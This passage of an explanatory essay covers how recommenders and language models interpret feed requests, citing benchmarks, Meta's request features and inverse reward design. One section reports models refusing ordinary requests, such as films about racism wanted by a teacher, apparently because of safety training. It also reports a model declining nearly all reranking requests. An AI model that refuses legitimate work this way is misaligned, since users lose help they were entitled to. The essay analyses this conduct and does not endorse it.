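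It is no safer to conclude that Hanna still wants documentaries because she asked for them. The feed could then offer her documentaries for years without her watching one, since every skip could be explained as weakness or bad timing. If she has a strong present bias, she may renew the request every Sunday, so even repeated requests don't show that she would be glad of the result. Each documentary she ignores also takes a place that could have gone to the clip on Roman roads, which she would have enjoyed and had no reason to regret.

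More observations would help distinguish the explanations. If Hanna would still make the same request and watches the documentaries at weekends, the system only needs to stop offering them on weekdays. If she would make the same request but skips them on free Saturdays too, she may admire documentaries more than she enjoys them, or she may dislike these particular ones. Offering her a few by different presenters could show which. If she no longer wants them even when she thinks about it on a Sunday, her preferences have probably changed. To find out whether the feed changed them, the platform would have to compare her with similar people who received a different feed, because her history can't show what she would have wanted without it.

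## When does a system misread a request?

A recommender can mishandle a request even when the wording is clear. Some respond to phrases like "less politics" by showing more politics. Others interpret the phrase correctly but can't identify which videos are political. Hanna's platform should therefore check that it carried out her request before asking whether she has changed her mind about documentaries.

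### Measuring whether a request worked

In *SteerEval*, Joyce Zhou and colleagues tested whether film recommenders respond when a user's natural-language profile changes. A language model wrote each profile from 50 films that a MovieLens user had rated. The researchers then added a sentence saying the user wanted, or didn't want, a certain kind of film, and compared the rankings before and after.

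The study used 94 film tags. Nineteen were genres, and the other 75 were content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where visitors vote on whether a film includes things that might upset people. Pairing each tag with each of ten users gave 940 cases for "more" of a tag and 940 for "less". In each case the system ranked 100 films of similar popularity, half of which matched the tag.

The measure, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen matching film ranks above a randomly chosen non-matching one. It is 1 if all the matching films come first, 0 if they all come last, and about 0.5 if the order is random. Suppose a list has two films with ghosts and two without, in the order ghost, no ghost, ghost, no ghost. The ghost film ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs of a ghost film and a non-ghost film, so the AUC is 0.75.

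Requests for more raised the AUC by 0.0476 on average, which puts the matching film ahead of the non-matching one in about 5 more pairs out of every 100. Requests for less lowered it by 0.0266, or fewer than 3 pairs in 100. In a list of 50 matching and 50 non-matching films, the average matching film rose about 2.4 places after a request for more and fell about 1.3 after a request for less. Someone looking at the top ten might not notice either change.

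Recommendations usually changed in the direction requested. The system recommended more matching films for 89 of the 94 tags when the request was for more, and fewer for 76 when it was for less. For the other 18 tags, asking for less either had no effect or led to more matching films.

Stronger wording helped a little. Asking for "no" films of a certain kind lowered the AUC by 0.033. Having a language model rewrite the whole profile, instead of adding a sentence at the end, lowered it by 0.038, perhaps because the rewriting removed older statements that conflicted with the new one. In a test on clothing profiles, Öncel and colleagues found little sign that rewriting damaged parts of the profile that the user wanted to keep. Two language models checked edits that added or removed a colour or a type of garment, and judged that the rest of the profile had kept its meaning at least 98% of the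 time.

Zhou and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, and gave it only each film's title and a short description. It was a weak recommender even before anyone made a request, placing the film the user watched next at about 20th out of 50, when guessing would have placed it between 25th and 26th. The results for single tags are also rough, because each is an average over only ten users.

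### Asking for less can bring more

For the figures above, the language model read the profile and predicted a rating for each film. Zhou and colleagues also tried a faster ranker, which embeds the profile and each film's description and recommends the films closest to the profile. It did better than the language model on requests for more, raising the AUC by 0.0636. But requests for less also raised the AUC, by 0.0473, when they should have lowered it. That increase is about as large as the one the language model produced on requests for more.

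This probably happens because an embedding mostly records what a text is about. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns politics and one for history. Hanna's profile mentions history documentaries and starts at 0.1 for politics and 0.9 for history. Adding "Hanna doesn't want to see politics" makes the profile more about politics, so the numbers might change to 0.5 and 0.7. As in CTRL-Rec, the system scores a video's match by multiplying each number in the profile by the video's corresponding number and adding the results.

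| Video | Politics | History | Match before | Match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party quarrel clip | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Hour-long video on the Black Death | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The quarrel is now a much better match, and the Black Death video is a worse one. With such a system, Hanna would see less politics if she never mentioned it. The same error occurs with real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers or more, without such labels.

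Spotify researchers found the same problem in 2026. In *Textual User Taste*, they added requests to listeners' written profiles and recomputed the embeddings. Requests such as "more jazz" raised the share of fitting tracks in the top 20 from 56% to 74%, averaged over eight genres and moods. But "no electronic music" moved the recommendations towards electronic music. The researchers conclude that a system needs explicit reasoning or a filter to handle dislikes. The test shows a fault in the method, but not how often Spotify users encounter it, because no listeners took part.

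Search engines have a related problem. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), on medical search, reports that embedding-based retrieval confuses papers on the same subject as a claim with papers that support it. To find papers that contradict a claim, its method returns to exact word matching and keeps sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of". This wouldn't help Hanna, because the "no" is in her request and a party quarrel contains no special phrase to look for. The problem is still open, and researchers are building new tests for it, such as *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026).

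A more useful remedy for Hanna is to separate what she wants from what she doesn't before computing any embeddings. *E-SENS* (2026) presents a search method that splits off the excluded part of a query, scores each result against that part too, and lowers the ranking score of any that match. The method needs extra computing and depends on splitting the query correctly. "Less politics, more long history videos" is easy to split, but "politics without the shouting" is harder because a careless split could exclude politics as well.

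Guo and colleagues explain that Meta's system for Instagram and Facebook also stores a request for less of something separately from the interests it infers. A filter then removes videos that the system has grouped under that subject, but the filter alone let some unwanted videos through. In a randomised test, the researchers also lowered the scores of videos that resembled the unwanted subject. The share of unwanted subjects that reappeared fell by 11.8% on the same day and by 24% after four weeks. These are relative reductions, so we can't tell from them how often people still saw what they had asked not to see.

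Language models that read the whole sentence handle "less" better than embeddings do, but they still have trouble with it. When Zhou and colleagues asked for more war films, the AUC rose by 0.145, one of the largest effects for any genre, so the model evidently recognised war films quite well. When they asked for none, the AUC fell by only 0.023. War films may already have ranked low for these ten users, leaving little room to fall. If they didn't, the model barely lowered their ranking even though it could identify them.

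### The system doesn't know what is in the film

The request to avoid films in which the dog dies had practically no effect. It lowered the AUC by 0.0011, or about three pairs out of 2,500. Requests to avoid films in which someone drowns worked hardly any better. The dog request is easy to understand, but the model had only a title and a short description of each film, and descriptions seldom reveal that a dog dies.

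Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a line to each film's description stating whether the tag applied. They kept the model, users and requests the same.

| Change in AUC | Without the added fact | With the added fact |
|---|---|---|
| More of a genre | +0.110 | +0.166 |
| Less of a genre | −0.065 | −0.150 |
| More of a content warning | +0.032 | +0.121 |
| Less of a content warning | −0.017 | −0.172 |

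Requests to avoid something on the warning list worked ten times as well once the model had the facts. The improvement was smaller for genres, presumably because a film's description usually makes its genre clear.

Even then, the result would disappoint someone who can't bear to watch a dog die. If the films she wants to avoid started out ahead in half of all pairs, they would still be ahead in about a third. A ranker that weighs the warning against a film's other attractions will sometimes rank the film highly anyway. Once the system has identified a film in which the dog dies, removing it would be simple and much more reliable.

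Getting the facts about each item is the harder part. Zhou and colleagues counted a film as matching if more than 75% of voters on the website said so, which requires people to have watched it and voted. But Hanna's feed is full of clips from the last few hours. One might show two politicians shouting at each other under the title "You won't believe how this ends", and a system that reads only titles and captions cannot tell that it is political. CTRL-Rec's fast model, which learned from a language model's judgements of films, would have the same difficulty with anything missing from its film summaries.

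Platforms can check whether a video matches a request by examining the video itself. Guo and colleagues report that twice a week Meta has a separate model examine about 8,000 pairs, each made up of a video and the declared interest it was meant to match. In the latest round, 87.2% of the views went to videos that were on the subject. Versions of this checking model agreed with human labels on 93% to 98% of 137 examples.

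That check covers only videos the system counted as matches. It would catch a cookery clip recommended to Hanna as history, but not a quarrel the system failed to recognise as politics. When someone asks to avoid a subject, the videos that get through are the ones the system didn't recognise.

### The model won't pass the request on

Zhou and colleagues set aside 53 of the 128 content warnings that were common enough to test. For each of the 53, more than a quarter of the language model's responses contained a refusal or badly misinterpreted the tag when it was asked to edit a profile to favor more such films, fewer, or both. This happened most often with requests for more films involving prejudice, graphic images or certain mental health problems. The researchers think the model's safety training was the likely cause.

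People have obvious good reasons to make some of these requests. A history teacher may want films about racism, and a man who has suffered racist abuse may want to avoid them. A tag was excluded if the model failed in either direction, so the man's request may often have worked when the teacher's didn't. Including all 128 warnings hardly changed the average results, probably because the main test added a ready-made sentence to the profile, so the model didn't have to write the edit.

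Newer models refuse some requests too. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on reordering YouTube recommendations to suit a viewing history. When the instructions called for partisan videos as well as relevant ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of 600 requests. Qwen3.8, another recent model, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini still produced rankings that the researchers could score.

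So refusals won't necessarily disappear as models improve, because they depend largely on what a company has trained its model to decline. A company may have good reasons for declining to build a one-sided political feed. But the user needs to know that her request was declined, or she will assume that the system accepted it and had nothing suitable to offer. Meta's system shows an error when it rejects an interest the user typed, so she at least knows to try different words or look elsewhere.

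### Losing the request in a long conversation

Someone who steers a feed by chatting with an assistant depends on it to apply what she said earlier. Suppose Hanna mentions that she is sick of party quarrels, talks about dinner and a broken boiler, and then asks what everybody is watching today. The obvious answer would include the quarrels, even though she said she was sick of them.

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, built a test called PrefEval from 1,000 situations. In one, a user says he doesn't like jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. They put unrelated conversation between the preference and the question, then checked whether the answer respected the preference. About 80% of answers did at first, but the figure fell below 30% after five exchanges and below 10% for most models after ten.

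The models often still had access to the preference but didn't use it. The table shows results for questions about restaurants, with and without a sentence reminding the model to consider what the user had said earlier.

| Answers that respected the preference | 10 exchanges later | With reminder | 300 exchanges later | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
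| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten exchanges, the reminder was nearly enough for two of the three models. After 300, only o1-preview still benefited from it. Reminders and similar prompts also caused new mistakes. Some models invented preferences, and others repeated the right preference but recommended something that went against it.

These are 2024 models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder task. It uses six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences sometimes change after a life event. One user likes philosophical, Socratic questions, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct advice, but never says that her preference has changed. The model has to choose the reply that suits her now from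 five options, one of which suits her old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. When a preference had changed, all 25 models picked the outdated option in more than 25% of their wrong answers, the share expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. Giving two of the newest models only the relevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the history didn't cause their errors. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

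It isn't clear that the models were always wrong to stay with the old preference. A language model invented each new preference, and many chief executives probably still enjoy a Socratic argument. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of the events these people had planned were followed by a large change in several related preferences. An assistant that assumes nothing has changed will therefore usually be right. The low scores partly reflect how hard it is to guess what somebody hasn't said, and the effect of the added sentence suggests that saying it helps.

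The simplest way to protect a request to a feed is to store it in a separate record, as Meta does, so that the system doesn't have to find it in an old conversation. The assistant can then make the opposite mistake and use a correctly remembered preference in an answer where it doesn't belong. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether models leave such preferences out.

### Better models or better data?

A current model would probably do better on *SteerEval*, but the closest evidence comes from a different task. Ghasemian and colleagues first asked their three models only to personalise the YouTube recommendations of people with right-leaning viewing histories. They then also asked the models to add variety and rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. The table shows the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another video.

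| Model | Personalise only | With the added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The drops range from 18 to 33 pairs in 100, compared with fewer than 3 in *SteerEval*. The two newer models responded more strongly than GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, as Llama 3.1 8B does, and still did far better than Llama had done with films, so age can't be the whole explanation. The YouTube models also had much more information than Hanna's six words would give a model. They worked from summaries, up to 150 words long, of what people said in each video, and from instructions that the researchers had written with care.

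A stronger model should seldom misread "long" in "long history videos" as describing the history. It should also handle "no", "except" and "unless" better, and apply a preference from last week without a reminder. These are reading mistakes, and the words contain everything needed to avoid them. Hanna will benefit only if the platform uses such a model at the stages that matter, including retrieval. If an embedding search has already filled the pool with party quarrels, even an excellent language model can do little with it.

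A system can correctly interpret a request to avoid films in which a dog dies and still recommend one if the film's description doesn't mention the death. A large model may have been trained on text about the ending of a famous film, but not about a video uploaded this morning. A model that can process video could detect the death, but checking every upload for everything that people might ask to avoid would take a lot of work. Platforms could reduce that work by starting with the subjects that users have actually named.

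Some labels would remain uncertain even after careful viewing. In Ghasemian and colleagues' study, two people labelled 300 videos as conspiratorial or extreme, or as neither. Their agreement score was only 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People would probably also disagree about whether a heated debate over closing a school is a party quarrel, and Hanna's request doesn't settle it.

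## What goes wrong when a request is followed too literally?

Suppose the platform correctly labels every video and interprets each of Hanna's six words. It removes all politics, including the polling date, and fills the top of her feed with the longest history videos it can find. Hanna can't say that the platform misunderstood her sentence, but this isn't the feed she wanted.

One of the sample results for CTRL-Rec also looks too literal. When Carroll and colleagues entered "Movies with inclement weather", the first three films were *Survive!*, *The Day After Tomorrow* and *The Perfect Storm*, which all have terrible weather. But someone who types this may want a slow love story with rain against a window, and it's impossible to tell from the request which kind of film they mean.

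### What a listener fills in

If someone says some of the apples are red, we assume that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this example to explain pragmatic interpretation, which means reading a phrase in light of what the speaker could have said instead. The idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that listeners work out what a speaker leaves unsaid by assuming the speaker is cooperating with them. This lets people be brief, and Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, likewise start from the observation that speakers use as few words as they can and leave the listener to fill the gaps.

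If Hanna had made her request to her sister, her sister would have understood much that Hanna left unsaid. She knows that Hanna votes and has a daughter at the local school. She would take "long" to mean about an hour, and she wouldn't assume Hanna wanted poorly made videos just because Hanna hadn't asked for good ones.

A ranker that scores videos only by how well they match the words of a request fails to account for what the user wants but didn't say. The problem is worst for the most obvious wishes, because people don't bother to state them.

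### How far to push "long"

The damage depends on how strongly the system optimizes for the literal wording of the request. Consider a hypothetical platform with 1,000 history videos. Hanna would consider about half of them well made, but most of the very long ones are unedited recordings or compilations read by a synthetic voice.

| Length | Videos | Well made |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | 600 | 300 |
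| 20 to 60 minutes | 250 | 150 |
| 1 to 2 hours | 100 | 60 |
| 2 to 5 hours | 40 | 8 |
| Over 5 hours | 10 | 0 |

If the system picks ten videos at random from those over 20 minutes, five or six will be well made, slightly more than if it had ignored length. If it picks from those over an hour, the number drops to four or five, and from those over two hours, to one or two. If it takes the ten longest, Hanna gets more than fifty hours of history videos, none of them worth watching.

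This failure happens only if the system tries to maximise length. A language model scoring videos from 1 to 5 would probably give an hour-long documentary and a nine-hour recording the same score, and the other ranking factors would determine their order.

### Why an incomplete request can backfire

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about instructions that leave something out. Their model makes these assumptions:

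- A person cares about L features of the world, and more of each is better.
- The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.
- The person's instruction mentions only J of the features, where J is less than L.
- The system pursues the instruction as far as it can, and the instruction never changes.

Their example is a recommender with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety, and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers tell the system to raise only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows how the scores of such a system change from an invented starting point with high scores for variety and well-being.

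| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the instruction helps, because the feed had too little of what the designers named. Then the overall value falls below where it started. The system's measure of success keeps improving during this decline because it covers only what the designers named.

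Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if such a system settles anywhere, every unmentioned feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could still lower it slightly to increase a feature in the instruction. They also prove that the overall value eventually falls below any given level, as long as some unmentioned feature can sink low enough. The proof requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad, as is typical when each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the last. It doesn't matter how the system optimises.

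Hanna's feed only partly fits these assumptions. Its features do compete, since every extra history video takes a place from something else. But her feed can't get worse without limit, because she can close the app. More importantly, most of the systems described earlier rank by other terms as well as the request, so the result applies less strongly to them than to a system that gives the request nearly all the weight, as CTRL-Rec did in its user study. Following requests also doesn't have to narrow what people see. In RecBot's three-month shopping test, Tang and colleagues found that the variety of product categories rose by 0.88% among products shown and by 1.44% among those clicked.

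The proof also suggests remedies, such as keeping everything the person didn't mention as it was. In Hanna's case, history videos could replace the quarrels, while the music and her sister's pictures stayed where they were. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that this is hard in general, because the system would need to know what all the unmentioned features are. *SteerEval* proposes a cruder version, mixing the steered recommendations with ordinary ones.

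The other remedy is to change the feed in small steps and let the person revise the instruction as she goes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step is an improvement if the person names whatever matters most to her at that moment, the system doesn't waste resources, and the changes are slow compared with how quickly she can react. A platform could raise history videos from 5 in every 100 to 10 and wait a few days, instead of jumping to 60. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the result among works on limiting how hard a system optimises.

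### Treating the words as evidence

Small steps limit the harm from reading a request literally, but the system still takes the request as a complete definition of what Hanna wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating an instruction as evidence of what the person wants, and interpreting it in the situation the person had in mind.

In one example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only grass and dirt, but once deployed it encounters lava. Her instruction gives no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight in. An instruction that did penalise lava would have produced the same behaviour on her test maps, so the robot can't infer from the missing penalty whether she minds lava.

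In symbols, w̃ is the goal Alice wrote down, w* is her true goal, and M̃ is the setting she had in mind. Inverse reward design works backwards from the written goal to the true one:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*)

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

The first line is Bayes' rule. The probability of a true goal, given what Alice wrote, is proportional to how likely she was to write it if that was her goal, times how plausible the goal was beforehand. The second line estimates how likely she was to write it, which is more likely the better the written goal would have worked. ξ is the path the robot would take in her setting if it followed the written goal, φ(ξ) lists that path's features, such as the amount of grass it crosses, and w* · φ(ξ) is the path's value by her true goal. E is the average over the paths the robot might take. β (beta) measures how good she is at choosing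 a written goal, and at β = 0 what she wrote gives no information about her true goal.

### Does "less politics" exclude the local election?

To apply the method to Hanna, suppose she wants her feed to drop either party quarrels alone or all politics, including election news. The platform knows from other users that 70% of people who complain about politics mean only the quarrels. Hanna could have written either "fewer party quarrels" or "less politics", which a literal feed would follow by removing everything political. The numbers are invented.

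The answer depends on what was in her feed that Sunday. If the campaign hadn't started, her feed contained quarrels but no election news, so the two requests would have had the same effect. She was then equally likely to write either one whether or not she wanted election news, so the chance that she wants it stays at 70%. The election corresponds to the lava because it turned up after she wrote the instruction.

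If her feed already had an election explainer every day, the two requests would have had different effects. Say that losing the quarrels is worth 3 points to her, and that getting the election wrong takes off 2. With β = 1, the chances are:

| What Hanna wants gone | Value of writing "less politics" | Value of writing "fewer party quarrels" | Chance she writes "less politics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the quarrels | 1 | 3 | e¹ / (e¹ + e³) = 12% |
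| All politics | 3 | 1 | e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 88% |

The chance that she still wants election news is then (0.7 × 0.12) / (0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.88), or about 24%. As with the apples, she would probably have said so if she had meant only the quarrels.

That conclusion depends on her choosing her words with some care. The chance that she wants election news falls to 4% if β is 2, but it is 46% if β is 0.5. A low β seems more realistic for a quick request, since people tend to describe feeds by topic even when topic isn't what bothers them.

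The platform also has to consider how bad each mistake would be. If missing election news she wants is five times as bad for Hanna as seeing an explainer she doesn't want, the platform should show the explainer whenever the chance that she wants it is above one in six. So it should show the explainer even at 24%, and hide it only at 4%.

### What the robot tests showed

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The maps used for writing the goal had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the later maps. The robot considered many goals Alice might have had and picked the path with the best worst-case result across them. In the simple versions of the test, it reliably avoided lava, while a robot that literally followed the written goal often crossed it.

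Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch of ground into a known type. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The robot using inverse reward design did worse because it was harder to infer Alice's goal from paths planned on the sorted ground. A feed that files every new video under an existing subject could mislabel unfamiliar videos in the same way.

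Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, because it plans for the worst case, the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. A feed this cautious would never show Hanna anything she hadn't already mentioned or watched. The researchers expect that asking the person follow-up questions will be essential.

No person wrote any of the goals in these tests. The method also assumes that people's errors are random, whereas requests seem to go wrong in systematic ways, such as leaving out whatever is hard to put into words. It can also find the true want only among those it considers. But *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes clear that the person need not have been able to write these wants down, so the system could consider "calm but serious" even if Hanna would never think of the phrase.

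### Preferences that turn up in the wrong place

Most of the evidence on what happens when a system applies a preference outside its intended situation comes from chatbots that remember what users tell them. In one test, a hypothetical user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two ways of sending web pages. An assistant that explains it with recipes has remembered her interest correctly but applied it to a question that isn't about food, which researchers call over-personalisation.

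Earlier tests mostly did not measure this problem. PrefEval, for example, penalized an assistant for forgetting a preference but not for mentioning it too often. Several benchmarks published in 2026 measure this overuse.

Feng and colleagues gave language models a user's preference and a question, and asked whether the preference should decide the answer, play some part, or have no effect. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. When the preference was irrelevant, people ignored it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 ignored it 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the instructions told the models to judge whether the preference applied.

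Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Their figures hardly support this, because the smallest model did worst. People scored 86%, which suggests that the right answers are also partly a matter of opinion.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,700 questions for 20 users with long conversation histories. They tested six models, each without a memory and with four memory systems, and checked the answers for irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement with the user, and repetition. Adding a memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without a memory, 78 with the simplest memory system and 38 with a more elaborate one.

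Part of that drop is inevitable, since a model without memory has no personal details to bring up. Comparing memory systems is more informative. The systems usually retrieved something about the user even when nothing was relevant to the question, and the models then gave the retrieved details more than twice as much attention, relative to length, as the question.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest set of models, 18 in all. It used 200 questions where some of the user's stored details were irrelevant and 100 where the details were needed. Irrelevant details distorted the median model's answers to 53% of the 200 questions. The table shows five of the models.

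| Model | Used an irrelevant detail | Failed to use all the relevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91% | 12% |

These figures don't show how often users meet the problem, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for questions that caused failures. In the tests with irrelevant details, they also counted a model as failing if any of three attempts went wrong. A common mistake was applying the user's traits to somebody else in the question. A feed could make the same mistake by showing Hanna hour-long documentaries when she looked for videos for her daughter.

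### Can a system learn when a preference applies?

Making a system apply preferences less can also make it miss relevant ones. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the stored details whose embeddings were similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, failures with irrelevant details fell from 50% to zero, but the models failed on 97% of the questions that needed a detail, up from 20%. When a language model chose the details instead, both changes were smaller. Failures with irrelevant details fell to 31%, and failures to use relevant ones rose from 19% to 27%.

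*BenchPreS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in formal writing, where many personal preferences are out of place. Models that followed preferences more when they were appropriate also followed them more when they weren't. The trade-off isn't absolute, though. In the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, performance on one task was only weakly related to performance on the other, and Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both.

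A model may recognise that a preference doesn't apply and still apply it. *PairPref* tests models on 1,227 pairs of situations. The models often picked the suitable reply when given options, but applied the preference in both situations when they wrote the answers themselves. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) therefore measures a model's decision about each preference separately from the answer it then writes.

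Feng and colleagues tried a remedy similar to inverse reward design. For each thing the user might mean, a language model predicts how the user would have phrased the request and compares that with the actual wording. The method combines the result with how plausible that meaning is for this user. Someone who wanted loud, rhythmic music would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep, so the method drops that preference.

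With the method, the share of preferences handled correctly rose from 40% to 52% on the researchers' own benchmark, and from 55% to 83% on a set of past failures from a commercial assistant. The claim that the method resolved about 80% of the bad cases makes the second gain sound larger than it was, because the model already got more than half of the individual decisions right without it. Reminding the model to consider whether each preference applied was evidently not enough for it to infer what the user meant, and lowered the share handled correctly to 24%.

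### When to take people at their word

A system that interprets requests instead of following them literally can also misjudge what users want. Suppose 1,000 people write "less politics" before an election campaign starts, and 300 of them want no election news at all. Some may work at the town hall and hear about the election all day. A platform that always acts on the more likely meaning will show election news to all 300. They said plainly what they wanted, but the platform didn't follow their request because most people who wrote the same words meant something else.

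The formula makes this worse for people with unusual tastes, because P(w*) usually comes from what other people want. It also gives a platform an excuse to discount requests that would reduce viewing time. If a user asks to stop seeing quarrels, for example, the platform can plausibly claim that she didn't mean all of them. Whether a platform should ever overrule a clear request for the user's own good is a separate question.

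Following requests literally also helps users learn how to word them. If "less politics" always removes all politics, Hanna can learn what the phrase does and choose a better one next time. If the platform instead reinterprets her request without telling her, she can't tell whether a video appears because of her wording, the platform's guess about her, or a mistake.

On the other hand, Hanna can object to an explainer she sees but not to one that was filtered out. For ordinary exclusions, this is a reason to interpret her request narrowly at first and apply it more strictly if she repeats it.

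That reasoning fails when seeing the item even once does the harm. Consider a woman who has had a miscarriage and asks not to see babies. Her cousin posts a picture of a newborn, and the platform estimates a 95% chance that she would be glad to see this family news. If a painful surprise is fifty times as bad for her as missing the picture, showing it has an expected harm of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, against 0.95 for leaving it out. The platform should therefore leave it out, even though she would probably be glad to see it.

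In her case, the platform should treat the request as a minimum. It can reasonably hide more than she named, such as advertisements for prams, but it shouldn't make exceptions she didn't ask for. The same applies to a person who avoids gambling or scenes of violence for similar reasons. People seldom explain such requests, and shouldn't have to, so the platform will often have to judge whether a request is of this kind from its subject or from a word like "never".

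Systems should also strictly follow limits that a person can state exactly. A shopper who asks for skirts under $50 may have only $50 to spend, so the system shouldn't treat her limit as flexible and offer one at $65.

Very specific wording also leaves less to interpret. If Hanna writes "no politics, not even the local election", she clearly had the election in mind, so a literal reading and inverse reward design both imply that the platform should remove the explainer.

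## Do platforms act on the requests they invite?

Apps differ in how they handle even a request as specific as "no politics, not even the local election." On Threads, Hanna could post the whole sentence, and it would apply for three days. Instagram's request panel works with topics, so it might use only "politics" and ignore the rest.

### What Meta's apps offer

Three of Meta's apps now let users request what they want to see. On Threads, a user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes this as a tool for temporary requests, such as more posts during a live basketball game or fewer about a series the user hasn't caught up on. The feature launched in February 2026 in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

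Instagram's version, Your Algorithm, started with short videos in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026. It shows users an AI-written summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them remove topics or type in new ones, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Facebook has a similar panel. When someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask a follow-up question that they can answer in their own words, according to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (October 2026).

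| | Threads | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the user asks | A public post | A panel of topics | A panel of topics, or a reply to a follow-up question |
| How long the request lasts | Three days | No end date announced | No end date announced |
| Sign that it had an effect | A note on posts shown because of the request | A label such as "From Running" | No label announced |

A request that lasts three days suits a basketball game, but Hanna would have to post about 120 of them to keep party quarrels out of her feed for a year. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the limit may change. He added that if people engage with a lot of the requested posts, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them similar ones.

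That works better for requests for "more" than for "less". If Hanna asks for history and likes ten history posts, those likes stay in her record after the request expires. But if she asks for fewer quarrels and the request works, she has fewer quarrels to react to. On the fourth day, the system has her old record of watching quarrels and little new evidence that she was happier without them.

On Facebook, requests can take effect within the same session. Meta says its system combines them with everything it has already learned about what the person enjoys, but its announcement doesn't give the weight of each. As the example with Hanna's five items showed, a request with a low weight can leave the order of a feed unchanged. The platform could still truthfully say it had taken her request into account.

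### Asking in public

Other people can see what someone asks for in a Dear Algo request. The woman who wanted to avoid pictures of babies after a miscarriage would have to tell her followers that she didn't want to see babies, and some of them would guess why. She could instead ask for more gardening posts and hope they replace the pictures of babies, but that request would hide what she needs from the system. Others might ask for posts that make them look well read.

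The Indian Express' *No more menu diving* reports that Meta makes requests public because they can help people discover trending topics and join larger conversations. It also notes that some people may not be comfortable sharing their preferences so openly.

Users can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. This could help with the articulation gap, because a person who can't describe what is wrong with their feed may recognise the problem in another person's words. But that person wrote the request about their own feed. A man who sees almost nothing but politics may write "less politics" and mean half as much. If Hanna reposts his request, it applies to a feed he has never seen. Campaigns and companies could also use reposting to promote themselves, by asking supporters to repost a request for more posts about them.

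Instagram and Facebook avoid most of these problems by taking requests in a panel or menu. Instagram users can share their interests in a story, but they don't have to do so to change their feed. For requests about health, money or grief, a private text box is better, and it could still offer sample requests to copy.

### What the box won't accept

Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* reports that in June 2026, Instagram replied to the request "posts from people I follow" by saying it had found no results. The tool accepted only interests, such as "rescue dogs" or "parenting humor".

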